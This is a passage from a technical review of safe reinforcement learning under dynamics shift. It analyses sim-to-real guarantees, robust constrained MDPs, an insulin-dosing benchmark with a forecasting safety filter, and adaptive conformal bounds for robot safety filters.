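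As and colleagues defend the substitute by arguing that v shows how sensitive the next state is to uncertain physics. When they mapped v for the pole on a cart, it was highest near the upright position, where small differences grow quickly, and it increased with the force applied to the cart. An error outside the randomised parameters would plausibly do the most damage where v is high.

They also prove a result about v. With high probability, the largest distance between a simulator and reality is at most

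C₁ v(s, a) + C₂ ε + √(C₃/n) + C₄/n

The last two terms shrink as n grows, but the ε term does not, because ε bounds how far reality and the individual simulators may be from the average simulator. A suitable λ can cover these extra terms if v never gets too small.

This result does not cover the most worrying cases. The proof measures ε by KL divergence, which again excludes transitions that are impossible in the average simulator. It also assumes a minimum spread among the simulators' predictions in every state, so it does not apply where they agree completely. This assumption is mild, according to As and colleagues, because real systems have noise. But noise that every simulator includes raises v even if the simulators agree about the physics. The constants also grow with the number of possible states, which is infinite for a robot with continuous positions and speeds.

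In the example with two actions, all the simulators are identical, yet v is positive because each prediction is random. With a large n, v is about 0.24 for the reckless action and 0.25 for the cautious one, so the cautious action gets a slightly larger penalty. If λ is below 3.6, the best policy still takes the reckless action some of the time and exceeds the real budget. If λ is above 3.6, no policy meets the penalised budget. Only λ = 3.6 gives the right answer, and nobody could pick that value without knowing the true probabilities.

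The experiments are more encouraging than the theory. In all six simulated transfers, the average penalty was at least as large as the actual difference in cost between training and test, though only just for the humanoid. This was true even for the race car, although none of its training simulators included tyre forces. The missing forces probably mattered most in fast manoeuvres, where the simulators' predictions already happened to differ. The penalty would not account for an unexpected patch of ice on a stretch where the car drives slowly and every simulator predicts the same thing.

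A related method, covered in a later section, measures disagreement among learned models of camera images instead of physics simulators.

### Planning for the worst dynamics in a set

A robust CMDP, the kind of problem that Ma and colleagues studied in the slippery gridworld, replaces the average over simulators with a maximum. The designer specifies an uncertainty set U, which *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes as the set of all plausible transition probabilities, for example those consistent with past data. The policy must then satisfy

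max over P in U of C_P(π) ≤ d

where C_P(π) is the cost under dynamics P. If the set for the gravel road contains the four simulators, the car has to stop even at 3 m/s², so it must brake fully from at least 16.7 m. That is less cautious than braking gently from 25 m. But if the real gravel allows only 2.5 m/s², full braking takes 20 m and the car crashes, whereas gentle braking still works.

This approach requires a set U that contains the real dynamics and a way to find the best policy for that set. Ma and colleagues assume that the worst-case value of a given policy can be computed, and efficient methods exist for many common sets. Finding the best policy is harder because reward and cost can have different worst cases, so a training step that improves one can harm the other until learning stalls.

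Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, presented an algorithm that works at each step on whichever is further from its target, instead of adding the two together. The paper claimed the first proof that such a method finds a near-optimal policy. According to an erratum now on the first page, this main result is incorrect, and finding a near-optimal policy is NP-hard even when the dynamics can vary independently for each state and action, so an efficient general algorithm is unlikely to exist.

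*SPiDR* still credits Kitamura and colleagues with guarantees of both safety and optimality. Losing the optimality guarantee is not so harmful, because a policy can be safe without being optimal. Any policy whose worst-case cost over U is within the budget is safe for every environment in U, whatever algorithm produced it.

### Guides trained with disturbed actions

A designer who can't describe U can instead disturb the agent during training. *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zubia, Simão and Jansen, 2025) trains a "guide" to move around safely while noise or an adversary alters its actions. A second agent, the student, then learns the actual task in a new environment, and the guide takes over as soon as the student incurs a cost.

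Their theorem says that a guide is safe in the new environment if it is safe under all dynamics within a distance δ of its training dynamics. It requires that the possible new dynamics lie within a bounded set, that a mapping from the new states to the old ones keeps all the information relevant to cost, and that the new budget is at least as large as the old one.

This is almost true by definition, since δ is the largest distance to any dynamics the guide might encounter. It is more useful to know how much action noise produces robustness up to a given δ. Zubia and colleagues say that a theoretical answer exists only in specific cases, so they rely on experiments.

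They tested guides on a simulated robot under 64 combinations of mass and friction, with both ranging from half to one and a half times their training values. The table compares guides trained without action noise to guides trained with a random-noise weight of 0.29. "Worst" is the expected cost under the worst combination.

| Obstacles | Budget | Worst, no noise | Worst, with noise | Average, no noise | Average, with noise |
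|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hazard | 5 | 805 | 3.2 | 317 | 0.1 |
| 5 hazards | 8 | 863 | 96 | 269 | 18 |
| 8 hazards, 8 vases | 25 | 537 | 859 | 89 | 168 |

Noise made the guide safe in the easiest layout, helped a lot in the second and made things worse in the third. Zubia and colleagues warn that these figures come from a single batch of guides and so can't show which noise level is best.

In the second layout, a student also trained on a robot with 50% more mass and half the friction. With the noise-trained guide, the student was almost completely safe from the first epoch. However, a robust guide was not always a good teacher. The guide also takes over only after a cost has occurred, so it can't prevent a fatal first collision.

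### A quadrotor and its tilt controller

When designers know exactly what the simulator leaves out, they can sometimes quantify the harm caused by the omission. Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, study systems in which one part drives another without being affected by it. For example, a quadrotor's tilt determines how it accelerates sideways, but its position does not affect its tilt. They train the policy in a simplified model where the quadrotor reaches any commanded tilt instantly. In the full system, a separate low-level controller moves the tilt toward the commanded value.

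If the policy's chance of leaving the safe region in the simplified model is at most δ, the full system stays safe for the whole run with probability at least

1 − δ − L(e₀ + βD)/(1 − α)

Here L measures how strongly an error in tilt can change the distribution of the next position and velocity. This L is different from the one in SPiDR's bound. The initial tracking error is e₀. A fraction α of the error remains after each step, and β is the error added per unit of change in the command. D is an upper limit on the total expected change in the commands over the run.

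With invented values of δ = 0.025, L = 0.1, e₀ = 0.1, β = 0.5, D = 0.5 and α = 0.5, the probability of staying safe is at least 90.5%. With a sluggish controller (α = 0.9), the guarantee drops to 62.5%. A long flight with many changes of direction can make the guarantee useless, because D keeps growing. For example, with α = 0.5 and D = 10, the formula gives a negative lower bound.

In a simulated test, the policy had to fly to a target on the edge of the safe region. Rabiei and colleagues varied how quickly the controller responded and how well it damped oscillations, and tested each setting from 100 starting conditions. Failures occurred only when the controller was both slow and poorly damped, which was also when tracking errors were largest.

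The guarantee assumes that the simplified model is exact once the tilt is correct. Wind or a heavier payload would break this assumption even with perfect tracking. Rabiei and colleagues suggest using a stricter δ in training to make up for tracking error, but that requires values for L, α, β and D.

### Testing a policy on another policy's data

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, object that SPiDR's guarantee applies to the training procedure and does not certify an individual policy in its actual environment. Their method, Dejavu, starts with a policy that already runs safely in that environment and uses data recorded from it to test each new candidate policy before the candidate takes any action there.

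The test gives more weight to records in which the old policy acted as the candidate would. If the candidate is twice as likely as the old policy to take a recorded action, the weight of the costs from that step onwards doubles. On average, the weighted costs equal the candidate's real cost. Dejavu approves the candidate once an upper confidence limit on this cost is within the budget. It also limits the probability of ever approving an unsafe policy, however many updates follow.

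A bad simulator can't invalidate this guarantee, but it increases the amount of real data that candidates need to pass. The guarantee depends on a safe starting policy and a known cap on the weights. Ten doublings in a row give a weight of 1,024, so Tangri and Calliess keep each candidate close to the policy it would replace. The recorded data must also come from the same environment the candidate will face. If the tyres wear down after the test, the result no longer applies to the car.

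## Glucose control tested on patients not seen in training

People respond differently to insulin and meals, so the dynamics change when a glucose controller trained on one patient is used on another. Doctors can't let it learn by trial and error on each new patient. The benchmark by Kwon and colleagues tests how well safe reinforcement learning performs under this shift, first without a filter and then with one that keeps a margin of 10 mg/dL.

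### The simulated patients

The simulator builds on the UVA/Padova model. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Type 1 Diabetes Blood Glucose Control* (2020) describes this as the first computer model that the US Food and Drug Administration accepted as a substitute for preclinical trials of certain insulin treatments. It uses differential equations to describe digestion, glucose and insulin, with different parameters for each of 30 virtual patients: ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults. Kwon and colleagues made three versions of each patient, one with type 1 diabetes and an insulin pump, one with type 2 and a pump, and one with type 2 and no pump.

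Every five minutes, the agent receives 14 numbers, including the glucose sensor's reading, the amount of insulin still active in the body, and the time and size of the next scheduled meal. It then recommends an insulin dose and an amount of carbohydrate. Pumps also deliver a steady background supply of insulin that the agent doesn't control. The simulator rejects some recommendations, such as insulin when the reading is below 70 mg/dL or a ninth dose in one day, so even an agent without a filter has some protection.

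An agent incurs cost when glucose leaves the range from 70 to 180 mg/dL, and the cost rises faster on the low side. The cost limit of 100 per simulated day is looser than it may seem. Under the published formula, keeping a patient's glucose at 64 mg/dL all day would give an undiscounted cost of about 91, so an agent could hold the patient below the clinical limit the whole time and still satisfy its constraint. This is one reason it matters that the benchmark evaluates agents by clinical measures instead of cost.

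Kwon and colleagues compared eight algorithms. Five of them (PPO-Lag, TRPO-Lag, RCPO, FOCOPS and CUP) adjust the weight of a penalty on cost during training, as in the Lagrangian methods described earlier. CPO chooses each update so that the new policy should satisfy the cost limit. PCPO improves the reward, then moves the policy back towards the limit. CRPO alternates between raising reward and lowering cost.

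Each algorithm trained a separate policy for every combination of diabetes type and age group, always on patient 01 of that group. Training ran in one-day episodes for five million steps, or about 47 years of simulated treatment. The policies then treated patients 02 to 10 of the same group for seven days without further learning. All results are averages over three training runs.

### Time in range and the risk index

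Time in range is the percentage of time that glucose spends between 70 and 180 mg/dL. According to the review *Time in range*, the consensus targets for most adults with diabetes are more than 70% of the time in range, less than 4% below it and less than 25% above it.

This measure treats a reading of 69 the same as one of 40. The risk index makes up for that by giving each glucose value G a risk score and averaging the scores:

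r(G) = 10 f(G)², where f(G) = 1.509 × [(ln G)^1.084 − 5.381]

According to *Diabetes Technology*, the score runs from 0 to 100 and is lowest at 112.5 mg/dL. The logarithm corrects for the fact that dangerous lows are much closer to normal than dangerous highs. Readings of 70 and 180 both score about 7.7, consistent with a talk at the *10th Annual Symposium on Self-Monitoring of Blood Glucose* that rated them equally risky. Readings of 50 and 250 both score about 22, so being 20 below the 70–180 range counts as much as being 70 above it.

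### Results without the filter

| Algorithm | Time in range, training patients (%) | Time in range, new patients (%) | Change (points) | Risk index, training patients | Risk index, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3 | 76.7 | −10.6 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| CUP | 89.4 | 77.7 | −11.7 | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1 | 75.4 | −12.7 | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CRPO | 84.9 | 74.5 | −10.5 | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3 | 75.2 | −10.1 | 4.1 | 6.2 |
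| RCPO | 83.0 | 74.1 | −8.9 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8 | 74.4 | −8.4 | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| PCPO | 36.7 | 38.8 | +2.0 | 20.3 | 20.0 |

Seven of the eight algorithms lost between 8.4 and 12.7 percentage points of time in range on new patients. Kwon and colleagues call this drop the safety generalisation gap. A ten-point drop means 2.4 more hours a day outside the target glucose range. The eighth algorithm, PCPO, did badly on both the training patients and the new ones, so it had failed to learn in the first place.

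On average, the seven still met the consensus target of 70% in range. They missed Kwon and colleagues' stricter criteria of more than 80% in range and a risk index below 5.

The size of the gap is also uncertain, because the paper gives two sets of figures for the unfiltered policies on new patients. CPO's time in range averages 80.0% over the three diabetes types in the appendix tables, but 76.7% in the main table. With the appendix figures, the seven gaps would be between 5.2 and 11.5 points. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, but the gap is clear in both sets.

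### New patients, a single training patient or longer episodes?

The test used new patients and episodes of seven days, compared with one day in training. In their conference slides, Kwon and colleagues present the longer episodes as a second kind of generalisation. However, according to their appendix, the results on training patients also come from seven-day episodes. The longer episodes affect both columns of the table, so they can't explain the gap between the columns on their own. They could still have lowered all the figures, but the paper doesn't report time in range for one-day episodes.

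It is harder to tell how much of the gap comes from training on a single patient, because none of the benchmark's runs trained on several. A policy trained on ten adults might cope much better with an eleventh, just as domain randomisation prepares a robot for a range of physical conditions.

Some patients may also be harder to treat than others. If patient 01 were easy to treat, every policy would do worse on patients 02 to 10, even a policy trained on them. Training a separate policy on each of those patients would show how much of the drop in performance comes from unfamiliarity, but Kwon and colleagues didn't do this either. The table therefore shows that good results on one patient don't carry over to others, but not how much better a policy could have done on them.

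Earlier studies usually trained the controller on the patient it would treat. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control* (2020) trained a controller from scratch for each patient or fine-tuned one trained on another patient. *Basal Glucose Control in Type 1 Diabetes using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) trained a general model for 1,500 simulated days, then adapted it to each patient for 30 more. Training on the individual patient removes much of the distribution shift, but a real patient would be exposed to the controller's mistakes during those 30 days.

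### Why a buffer of ε is enough

The filter checks the policy's recommendations with a forecaster called BA-NODE and leaves the policy itself unchanged. BA-NODE combines several learned models of how glucose changes, weighting them to fit the patient's recent data without retraining. For each candidate action, it predicts glucose over the next two hours. The filter flags the action if the lowest predicted value is below 80 mg/dL or the highest is above a limit set somewhat below 180.

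Kwon and colleagues justify the lower threshold with a short theorem. Write G(τ) for the true glucose at a future time τ and Ĝ(τ) for the forecast. The theorem assumes that, for any action,

P( Ĝ(τ) − G(τ) ≤ ε at every τ in the next two hours ) ≥ 1 − α

In words, the forecast never overestimates glucose by more than ε during the two hours, except with probability α or less. If the filter uses a threshold of 70 + ε, the proof takes three steps:

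1. The filter allows an action only if Ĝ(τ) is at least 70 + ε at every τ.
2. With probability at least 1 − α, the true value G(τ) is at least Ĝ(τ) − ε at every τ.
3. In that case, G(τ) is at least 70 + ε − ε = 70 throughout.

Suppose ε is 10 and the lowest forecast is 83. If the forecast is at most 10 too high, the patient's glucose stays at or above 73, but if it is 14 too high, glucose may fall to 69. The same argument works for high glucose with the signs reversed.

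The theorem is correct, but its assumption is demanding. The error must stay within ε at all 24 points of the forecast, which is harder than being accurate at a typical point. The probability must also hold in each situation separately, because the filter is more likely to pass actions whose forecasts are too high. Suppose 50 of 1,000 forecasts overestimate glucose by more than 10. If the filter rejects 600, all 50 could be among the 400 that pass, which would raise the share of bad forecasts from 5% to 12.5%.

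α applies to a single two-hour forecast. A week contains 84 two-hour periods, so an α of 5% would allow low glucose in about four of them.

### Differences between the theorem and the program

In the theorem, a flagged action never happens, but the actual filter only makes it less likely. The filter subtracts 5, 10 or 15 from the logarithm of the action's probability, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. Kwon and colleagues chose this penalty separately for each algorithm.

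With a penalty of 5, a flagged action keeps about 1/148 of its weight relative to the others, so the filter protects the patient least when the policy strongly favors a dangerous dose. If the policy gives a dangerous dose a probability of 99% and a safe one 1%, the dangerous dose still has a probability of 40% after the penalty. A penalty of 10 would reduce it to about 0.5%.

It also checks only the policy's most likely insulin doses, each combined with every possible meal size. According to the appendix, the theorem doesn't cover other actions.

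The biggest departure from the theorem is that the filter stops forecasting when the current reading is between 60 and 80. In this range, small amounts of noise made the filter overreact and repeatedly recommend rescue carbohydrates, so Kwon and colleagues relied on the policy there instead. Below 60, a fixed rule recommends carbohydrates (15 g, for example) and discourages all insulin.

As a result, the filter stops forecasting in a range that includes the 70 mg/dL limit the forecasts are supposed to protect. If a patient's reading is 79 and falling, the filter doesn't check whether the next dose would take it below 70. Two other rules still provide some protection, but they don't predict where glucose is heading. One, described in the appendix, discourages all but the smallest insulin doses between 70 and 180, and the other, in the simulator, rejects insulin below 70.

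Sensor error can also use up part of the margin. The simulated sensor can drift by up to 10% in either direction, not counting random noise, so a reading of 80 mg/dL may mean a true value of about 73. Because the forecaster adds its predicted changes to the latest reading, its forecast would then be about 7 mg/dL too high even if the predicted changes were correct. That takes up 7 of the margin's 10 mg/dL.

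### How large the forecast errors were

According to the appendix, the buffer is about twice the forecaster's root-mean-square error, a measure of typical error that gives large misses extra weight. This error was 4.4 mg/dL in the main test, and twice that is 8.8, roughly the 10 that the filter uses. The paper gives no value for α. If the errors followed a bell curve centred on zero, about 98% of predictions for any single time would exceed the true value by no more than twice the root-mean-square error. A smaller share of complete two-hour forecasts would stay within this buffer, since one large error puts the whole forecast outside it.

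Kwon and colleagues obtained the 4.4 from five days of simulated data that the forecaster hadn't trained on. Another table in the appendix, for data labeled the "unseen test set", gives average absolute errors of 8.1 to 30.0 mg/dL, depending on the patient group, compared with 2.8 mg/dL in the main test. The paper doesn't explain why the errors differ.

The table below applies the same rule of twice the error to these larger figures. The proper buffers, based on root-mean-square error, would be at least this wide, because that error is never smaller than the average absolute error.

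| Patient group | Average error (mg/dL) | Lower threshold, at least | Upper threshold, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1, children | 30.0 | 130 | 120 |
| Type 1, adolescents | 16.3 | 102 | 148 |
| Type 1, adults | 12.8 | 96 | 154 |
| Type 2 with pump, children | 20.0 | 110 | 140 |
| Type 2 with pump, adolescents | 8.8 | 88 | 162 |
| Type 2 with pump, adults | 8.1 | 86 | 164 |
| Type 2 without pump, children | 19.1 | 108 | 142 |
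| Type 2 without pump, adolescents | 8.6 | 87 | 163 |
| Type 2 without pump, adults | 8.4 | 87 | 163 |

By this standard, a threshold of 80 is too low for every group. For children with type 1 diabetes, a wide enough margin would put the lower threshold above the upper one, so the filter would flag every action. These patients need better forecasts rather than a wider margin.

The forecaster's personal weights reduced the average error by only 1% to 10% compared with one fixed set of weights per diabetes type. For children with type 1 diabetes, the error fell from 31.1 to 30.0.

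So the buffer of 10 is a reasonable guess based on the smaller set of errors, and the experiments don't show that the theorem's guarantee holds for new patients. To find the missing α, one could measure how often forecasts for these patients are more than 10 too high at any point in two hours. The next section describes another option, an error bound that adapts during use.

### What the filter gained

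A filter can help without meeting the theorem's conditions. For example, a forecaster that overestimates glucose by 15 for every dose can still rank a large dose as riskier than a small one. The table shows how the filter changed time in range and the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of glucose divided by its mean) for new patients. A lower coefficient means steadier glucose, and *Expert Panel Recommendations for Use of Standardized Glucose Reporting System* gives a clinical target of at most 36%.

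| Algorithm | Time in range, type 1 | Time in range, type 2 with pump | Time in range, type 2 without pump | Variation, type 1 | Variation, type 2 with pump | Variation, type 2 without pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | +4.7 | +13.5 | +5.2 | −2.6 | −6.7 | −2.8 |
| CUP | −0.2 | +4.2 | +3.7 | −0.7 | +0.5 | −3.9 |
| FOCOPS | +3.1 | +3.5 | +5.4 | −4.3 | −0.4 | −1.5 |
| CRPO | +7.8 | +8.0 | +11.8 | −1.2 | 0.0 | −7.3 |
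| PPO-Lag | +8.1 | +14.2 | +4.5 | −3.2 | −5.5 | +4.4 |
| RCPO | +6.9 | +12.7 | +0.9 | −3.9 | −0.8 | +5.0 |
| TRPO-Lag | +5.8 | +4.1 | +0.7 | −0.4 | −0.8 | +5.5 |
| PCPO | −0.1 | +2.0 | +2.9 | −3.6 | −0.1 | −0.5 |

Time in range rose in 22 of the 24 combinations and fell negligibly in the other two. The best result was with CPO for type 2 diabetes with a pump, where the filter raised time in range from 81.5% to 95.1%.

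Kwon and colleagues report an average gain of 6.1 points for type 1 diabetes, but the eight gains in their table average 4.5. In the text, they don't mention excluding any algorithms, but leaving out CUP and PCPO, the two that didn't improve, brings the average to about 6.1.

Gains were least consistent for type 2 diabetes without a pump. Three algorithms gave patients more variable glucose with the filter, and TRPO-Lag's coefficient of variation ended just above the 36% target. Kwon and colleagues think the filter's rescue carbohydrates increased the variability by making glucose rise suddenly. They consider this acceptable when the risk index and the number of lows fall. The largest gain in this group, CRPO's 11.8 points, has a reported spread of zero between training runs, which suggests it comes from a single run.

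Contrary to what the appendix argues, the larger gains in type 2 diabetes don't show that the filter helps more as patients differ more from those in training, because the type 2 policies were also trained on type 2 patients. The results also don't show that the filter narrows the generalisation gap, since the comparison covers only new patients. If the filter raised time in range by just as much on patient 01, the gap would be as wide as before.

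The two best-known algorithms gained less in a second run of the full experiment, with patients following every recommendation. Averaged over the three diabetes types, CPO gained 3.5 points instead of 7.8, and PPO-Lag gained 5.6 instead of 8.9. These results use whichever penalty gave the highest time in range, so they may slightly overstate the gains. When patients followed only half of the recommendations, CPO gained 3.6 points and PPO-Lag gained 5.0.

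### Fixed rules: fewer lows, more highs

Kwon and colleagues also tested a filter that doesn't use forecasts, modelled on the safety features of commercial insulin pumps. It gives carbohydrates and stops insulin when glucose is below 70 mg/dL, and blocks insulin when glucose is below 100 and falling. Above 250, it forces a correction dose unless at least two units of insulin are still active.

These rules lowered time in range in 18 of the 24 combinations. A correction dose could push glucose too low, which triggered rescue carbohydrates that sent it back up. For PPO-Lag in type 1 diabetes, time in range fell from 78.7% to 73.2% and the risk index rose from 5.5 to 9.4. The rules did better than the forecasting filter for PCPO without a pump, probably because they can override a bad policy, whereas the filter only reweights the actions the policy proposes.

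The comparison changes if the failure set contains only glucose below 70 mg/dL, the limit to which the 10 mg/dL margin applies. The fixed rules led to fewer low-glucose events than the forecasting filter in 21 of the 24 combinations. For CPO in type 1 diabetes, their rate was 12.4% without a filter, 5.5% with forecasts and 1.8% with fixed rules. But high-glucose events were more common with fixed rules, at 7.1%, compared with 0.3% without a filter and 0.2% with forecasts.

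These rates and time in range don't add up to 100%, so the rates aren't simply shares of time and we can't compare them directly with the consensus targets. But those targets allow far more time above the range than below it. A doctor whose main worry is low glucose might reasonably prefer the fixed rules, despite their worse risk index.

The forecasting filter also took 33 to 41 times as long to run as the policy alone, though this may matter little when decisions are five minutes apart. It intervened on 28% to 34% of decisions for the seven algorithms that had learned the task, so errors in its forecasts affect everyday treatment as well as emergencies.

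### Unannounced meals and acute stress

Kwon and colleagues warn that extreme events, such as unannounced meals or acute stress, may invalidate the forecasts. The forecaster can partly infer how new patients differ from patient 01 from their recent data, but it cannot predict an unannounced meal from the last few hours of readings.

In the simulator, both the agent and the forecaster receive the time and size of the next scheduled meal. An unannounced meal makes the forecast too low, which mainly threatens the upper limit. A skipped meal is more dangerous for the 10 mg/dL margin. If the agent has already given insulin for the meal, the forecast still includes carbohydrates the patient never eats. It could overestimate glucose by far more than 10 mg/dL while the insulin is active.

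## Adjusting the margin from recent prediction errors: simulated robots with changed physics

The glucose filter kept the same 10 mg/dL buffer for every patient, although its forecasts were much worse for some patients than for others. Conformal prediction instead sets the buffer using the forecaster's past errors. An adaptive version keeps updating the buffer, so it can grow when the environment changes.

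### Ranking past errors

Suppose a forecaster has made t predictions and we know the size of each error. We want a bound that the next error exceeds with probability at most δ. Conformal prediction sorts the t errors from smallest to largest and takes the one at position

⌈(t + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 errors and δ = 0.02, the position is 100 × 0.98 = 98, so the bound is the 98th smallest error, which is also the second largest.

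This works because the next error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, as long as it arises in the same way as the other 99. It exceeds the 98th smallest old error only if it takes one of the top two places, which has a probability of 2%. The argument requires no model of the forecaster or the error distribution, but it needs at least 49 old errors, because with fewer the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list.

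The 2% chance that an error exceeds the bound is an average over many possible lists of 99 errors. Some lists happen to contain unusually small errors, and if the errors are independent, about one list in 26 gives a bound that new errors would exceed more than 5% of the time. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) aims for bounds that hold for the particular list in hand, and to get them it assumes that the errors are independent and identically distributed.

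### How a wet road breaks exchangeability

The ranking argument needs only the weaker assumption of exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new errors would not change their joint probability distribution. An error's size therefore does not indicate when it happened.

The braking car shows how this fails. Its forecaster predicts the car will stop in 10 m from a speed of 10 m/s. On dry asphalt, where deceleration varies between 4.8 and 5.2 m/s², the forecast is never off by more than 0.42 m, so the conformal bound is at most 0.42 m. On the wet road the car needs 16.7 m to stop, so the forecast is off by 6.7 m every time and the miss rate is 100% instead of 2%.

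Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, warn that the guarantees of conformal motion planners fail in this way when the deployment environment differs from the training one. Their remedy includes "robust" conformal prediction, which widens the bound to allow for a limited difference between two distributions. For example, if a shift changes the probability of any event by at most one percentage point, a bound calibrated to miss at most 1% of the time will miss at most 2% of the time after the shift. With 99 errors, keeping to that 2% limit means setting the bound at the largest error instead of the second largest.

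Rahaman and colleagues use this allowance to cover the difference between real data and a generative model's output, and their plans stayed safe under several kinds of shift in simulation. But to set the allowance, someone has to know how large the difference can be. The car's errors on dry and wet roads don't overlap, so no finite bound calculated from dry stops alone can be guaranteed to cover the wet ones.

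A controller can also break exchangeability by itself. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that updating the margins changes how the agents behave, which can change later errors. A robot with a wider margin takes different paths, where its forecasts may be less accurate.

### Widening the bound after a miss

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, do without exchangeability. They replace the fixed δ in the ranking with a number δₜ that changes after every prediction:

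δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + η(δ − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and η is the step size, set to 0.005 in the experiments. A lower δₜ selects a larger error from the list, which widens the bound. With a target δ of 0.02, each miss lowers δₜ by 0.0049 and each success raises it by 0.0001. Because 49 successes cancel one miss, the rule steers the miss rate towards 2%.

On the wet road, suppose the list still contains only the 99 dry errors. The first three forecasts miss, and δₜ falls from 0.02 to 0.0053. The formula now gives position 100 in a list of 99, so the bound becomes infinite. An infinite bound can't miss, so δₜ rises slowly until the bound is finite again, and the next forecast misses. From then on, the rule misses once every 50 steps, which is exactly 2%, but the bound is always either far too small or infinite.

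Designers therefore also add new errors to the list. Once it contains enough wet stops, the bound settles near 6.7 m, which is useful.

Gibbs and Candès prove that over T steps the miss rate differs from δ by at most

(max{δ₁, 1 − δ₁} + η) / (Tη)

whatever process generates the data. For too many misses, their proof implies a tighter limit. Starting from δ₁ = 0.02, there can be at most 25 misses in the first 1,000 steps, only five more than the target.

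The misses can still come all at once. Suppose a car drives 5,000 steps without a miss on a smooth road where forecasts are better than in calibration. δₜ climbs to 0.52, and the bound shrinks to about the median of the old errors. If the road then ices over, there can be 105 misses in a row before the bound becomes infinite. The miss rate over the whole drive would be 2.1%, close to the target. Ranking only the latest 99 errors would help, but it would still take about 35 misses before errors on the ice started to set the bound.

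A larger η makes the bound react faster but also makes it less stable. At η = 0.05, a single miss when δₜ = 0.02 makes the bound infinite. The wet road shifts the average error. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) notes that an extreme shift of this kind can make every forecast miss, whereas a large increase in the spread of errors still leaves some forecasts accurate.

Misses can also concentrate in dangerous states. Gibbs and Candès acknowledge that the miss rate may remain above or below its target in some states. If a robot spends 2% of its time steps right beside obstacles, the bound could fail at all of those steps and no others, and still meet a 2% target.

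Gibbs and Candès tested the rule on stock market volatility and on county vote totals in the 2020 US presidential election. Its coverage stayed close to the 90% target even where a fixed rule did badly, for example on the shares of the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. Unlike a robot's forecasts, however, the forecasts in these tests did not influence what happened next.

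### Inferring the physics from recent movements

*Runtime Safety through Adaptive Shielding* (Kwon, Topcu and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety filter that uses the adaptive rule for robots whose physics changes between episodes. The filter adapts both its forecasts and its error bound. Kwon and Feng, two of the four researchers, also wrote the glucose study.

The forecasts come from a function encoder, which adds up the outputs of several neural networks:

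ŝ′ = b₁g₁(s, a) + b₂g₂(s, a) + … + b_k g_k(s, a)

Here ŝ′ is the predicted next state after action a in state s. The researchers train the networks g₁ to g_k in advance on 1,000 episodes and then freeze them. During use, the program recalculates only the coefficients b₁ to b_k, using ordinary least squares to fit recent transitions. This takes little time because the navigation tasks use only three coefficients. The policy also receives the coefficients as inputs, so it can adjust its driving to the current physics.

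For the braking car, a single coefficient might be enough: the deceleration at full braking, b. If the car loses 0.5 m/s in a tenth of a second, b is 5 m/s², and if it loses only 0.3 m/s, b is 3 m/s². With the lower value, the forecaster predicts a stopping distance of 16.7 m, and the car can brake earlier next time. But the car has to brake on the wet road first, since driving at constant speed reveals little about its grip.

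At each step, the filter first compares the current margin with the most that the robot could lose in one step. If the margin is larger, any action is safe for now and the policy acts freely. Otherwise, the filter draws a number of candidate actions from the policy (between 5 and 50 in the experiments) and scores each one:

score = ν(ŝ′) − 2LΓ

- ν(ŝ′) is the predicted margin, for example the distance to the nearest obstacle minus the required clearance.
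- Γ is the adaptive conformal bound on the error in the predicted state. Kwon and colleagues aim for a miss rate of 2%.
- L is the most that the margin can change per unit of error in a position. For a distance, L is 1, because moving the robot by 1 cm changes its distance from an obstacle by at most 1 cm.

Γ is doubled because the predicted positions of the robot and the obstacle can each be wrong by up to Γ. If an action has a predicted margin of 30 cm and Γ is 8 cm, the action scores 30 − 16 = 14 cm and passes. If a change in physics makes the predictions worse and Γ rises to 16 cm, the same action scores 30 − 32 = −2 cm and fails.

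The filter picks at random among the highest-scoring candidates that pass. If none passes, it carries out the one with the highest score anyway, which is the action with the largest predicted margin. The adaptive bound makes no difference in that case, because 2LΓ is the same for every candidate and so affects which ones pass but not their order.

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) applies the same adaptive rule to a learned reachability value, but its filter can also switch to a backup policy trained for safety. It does so when repeated misses make the rule's bound infinite. This is a more sensible response to a forecaster that keeps failing, although a change in dynamics may also have made the backup policy unreliable.

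Kwon and colleagues usually predict only one step ahead, to save time and to stop errors from building up. A distance margin ignores momentum, so during training they give the policy a bonus for actions with a low expected future cost, which is meant to keep the robot out of situations where a collision is unavoidable. *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (2026) extends the adaptive bounds to forecasts of several steps, but its guarantee also covers only the long-run average.

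### The Safety Gymnasium test

Kwon and colleagues tested the filter with two simulated robots, Point and Car, on four Safety Gymnasium tasks. The robots had to reach a goal, press a button, push an object or drive in a circle without entering hazards or leaving a permitted area. At the start of each episode, the simulator multiplied gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction by separate random factors.

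In training, these factors ranged from 0.3 to 1.7. In the shifted test, each was between 0.15 and 0.3 or between 1.7 and 2.5, so a robot could be more than twice as heavy as normal with less than a third of the normal friction. In the circle task, damping only increased, because low values made the simulator unstable. The other three tasks also had two extra hazards. The researchers trained each method with three random seeds and tested every policy for 100 episodes.

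The competing algorithms received the true physics parameters as inputs, while the new method had to infer them. Varying physics is hard to handle even with this information. When Kwon and colleagues tested six existing algorithms on the Point robot, the overall return fell from 25.9 under fixed physics to 16.5 under varying physics, and the cost rose from 18.0 to 38.4.

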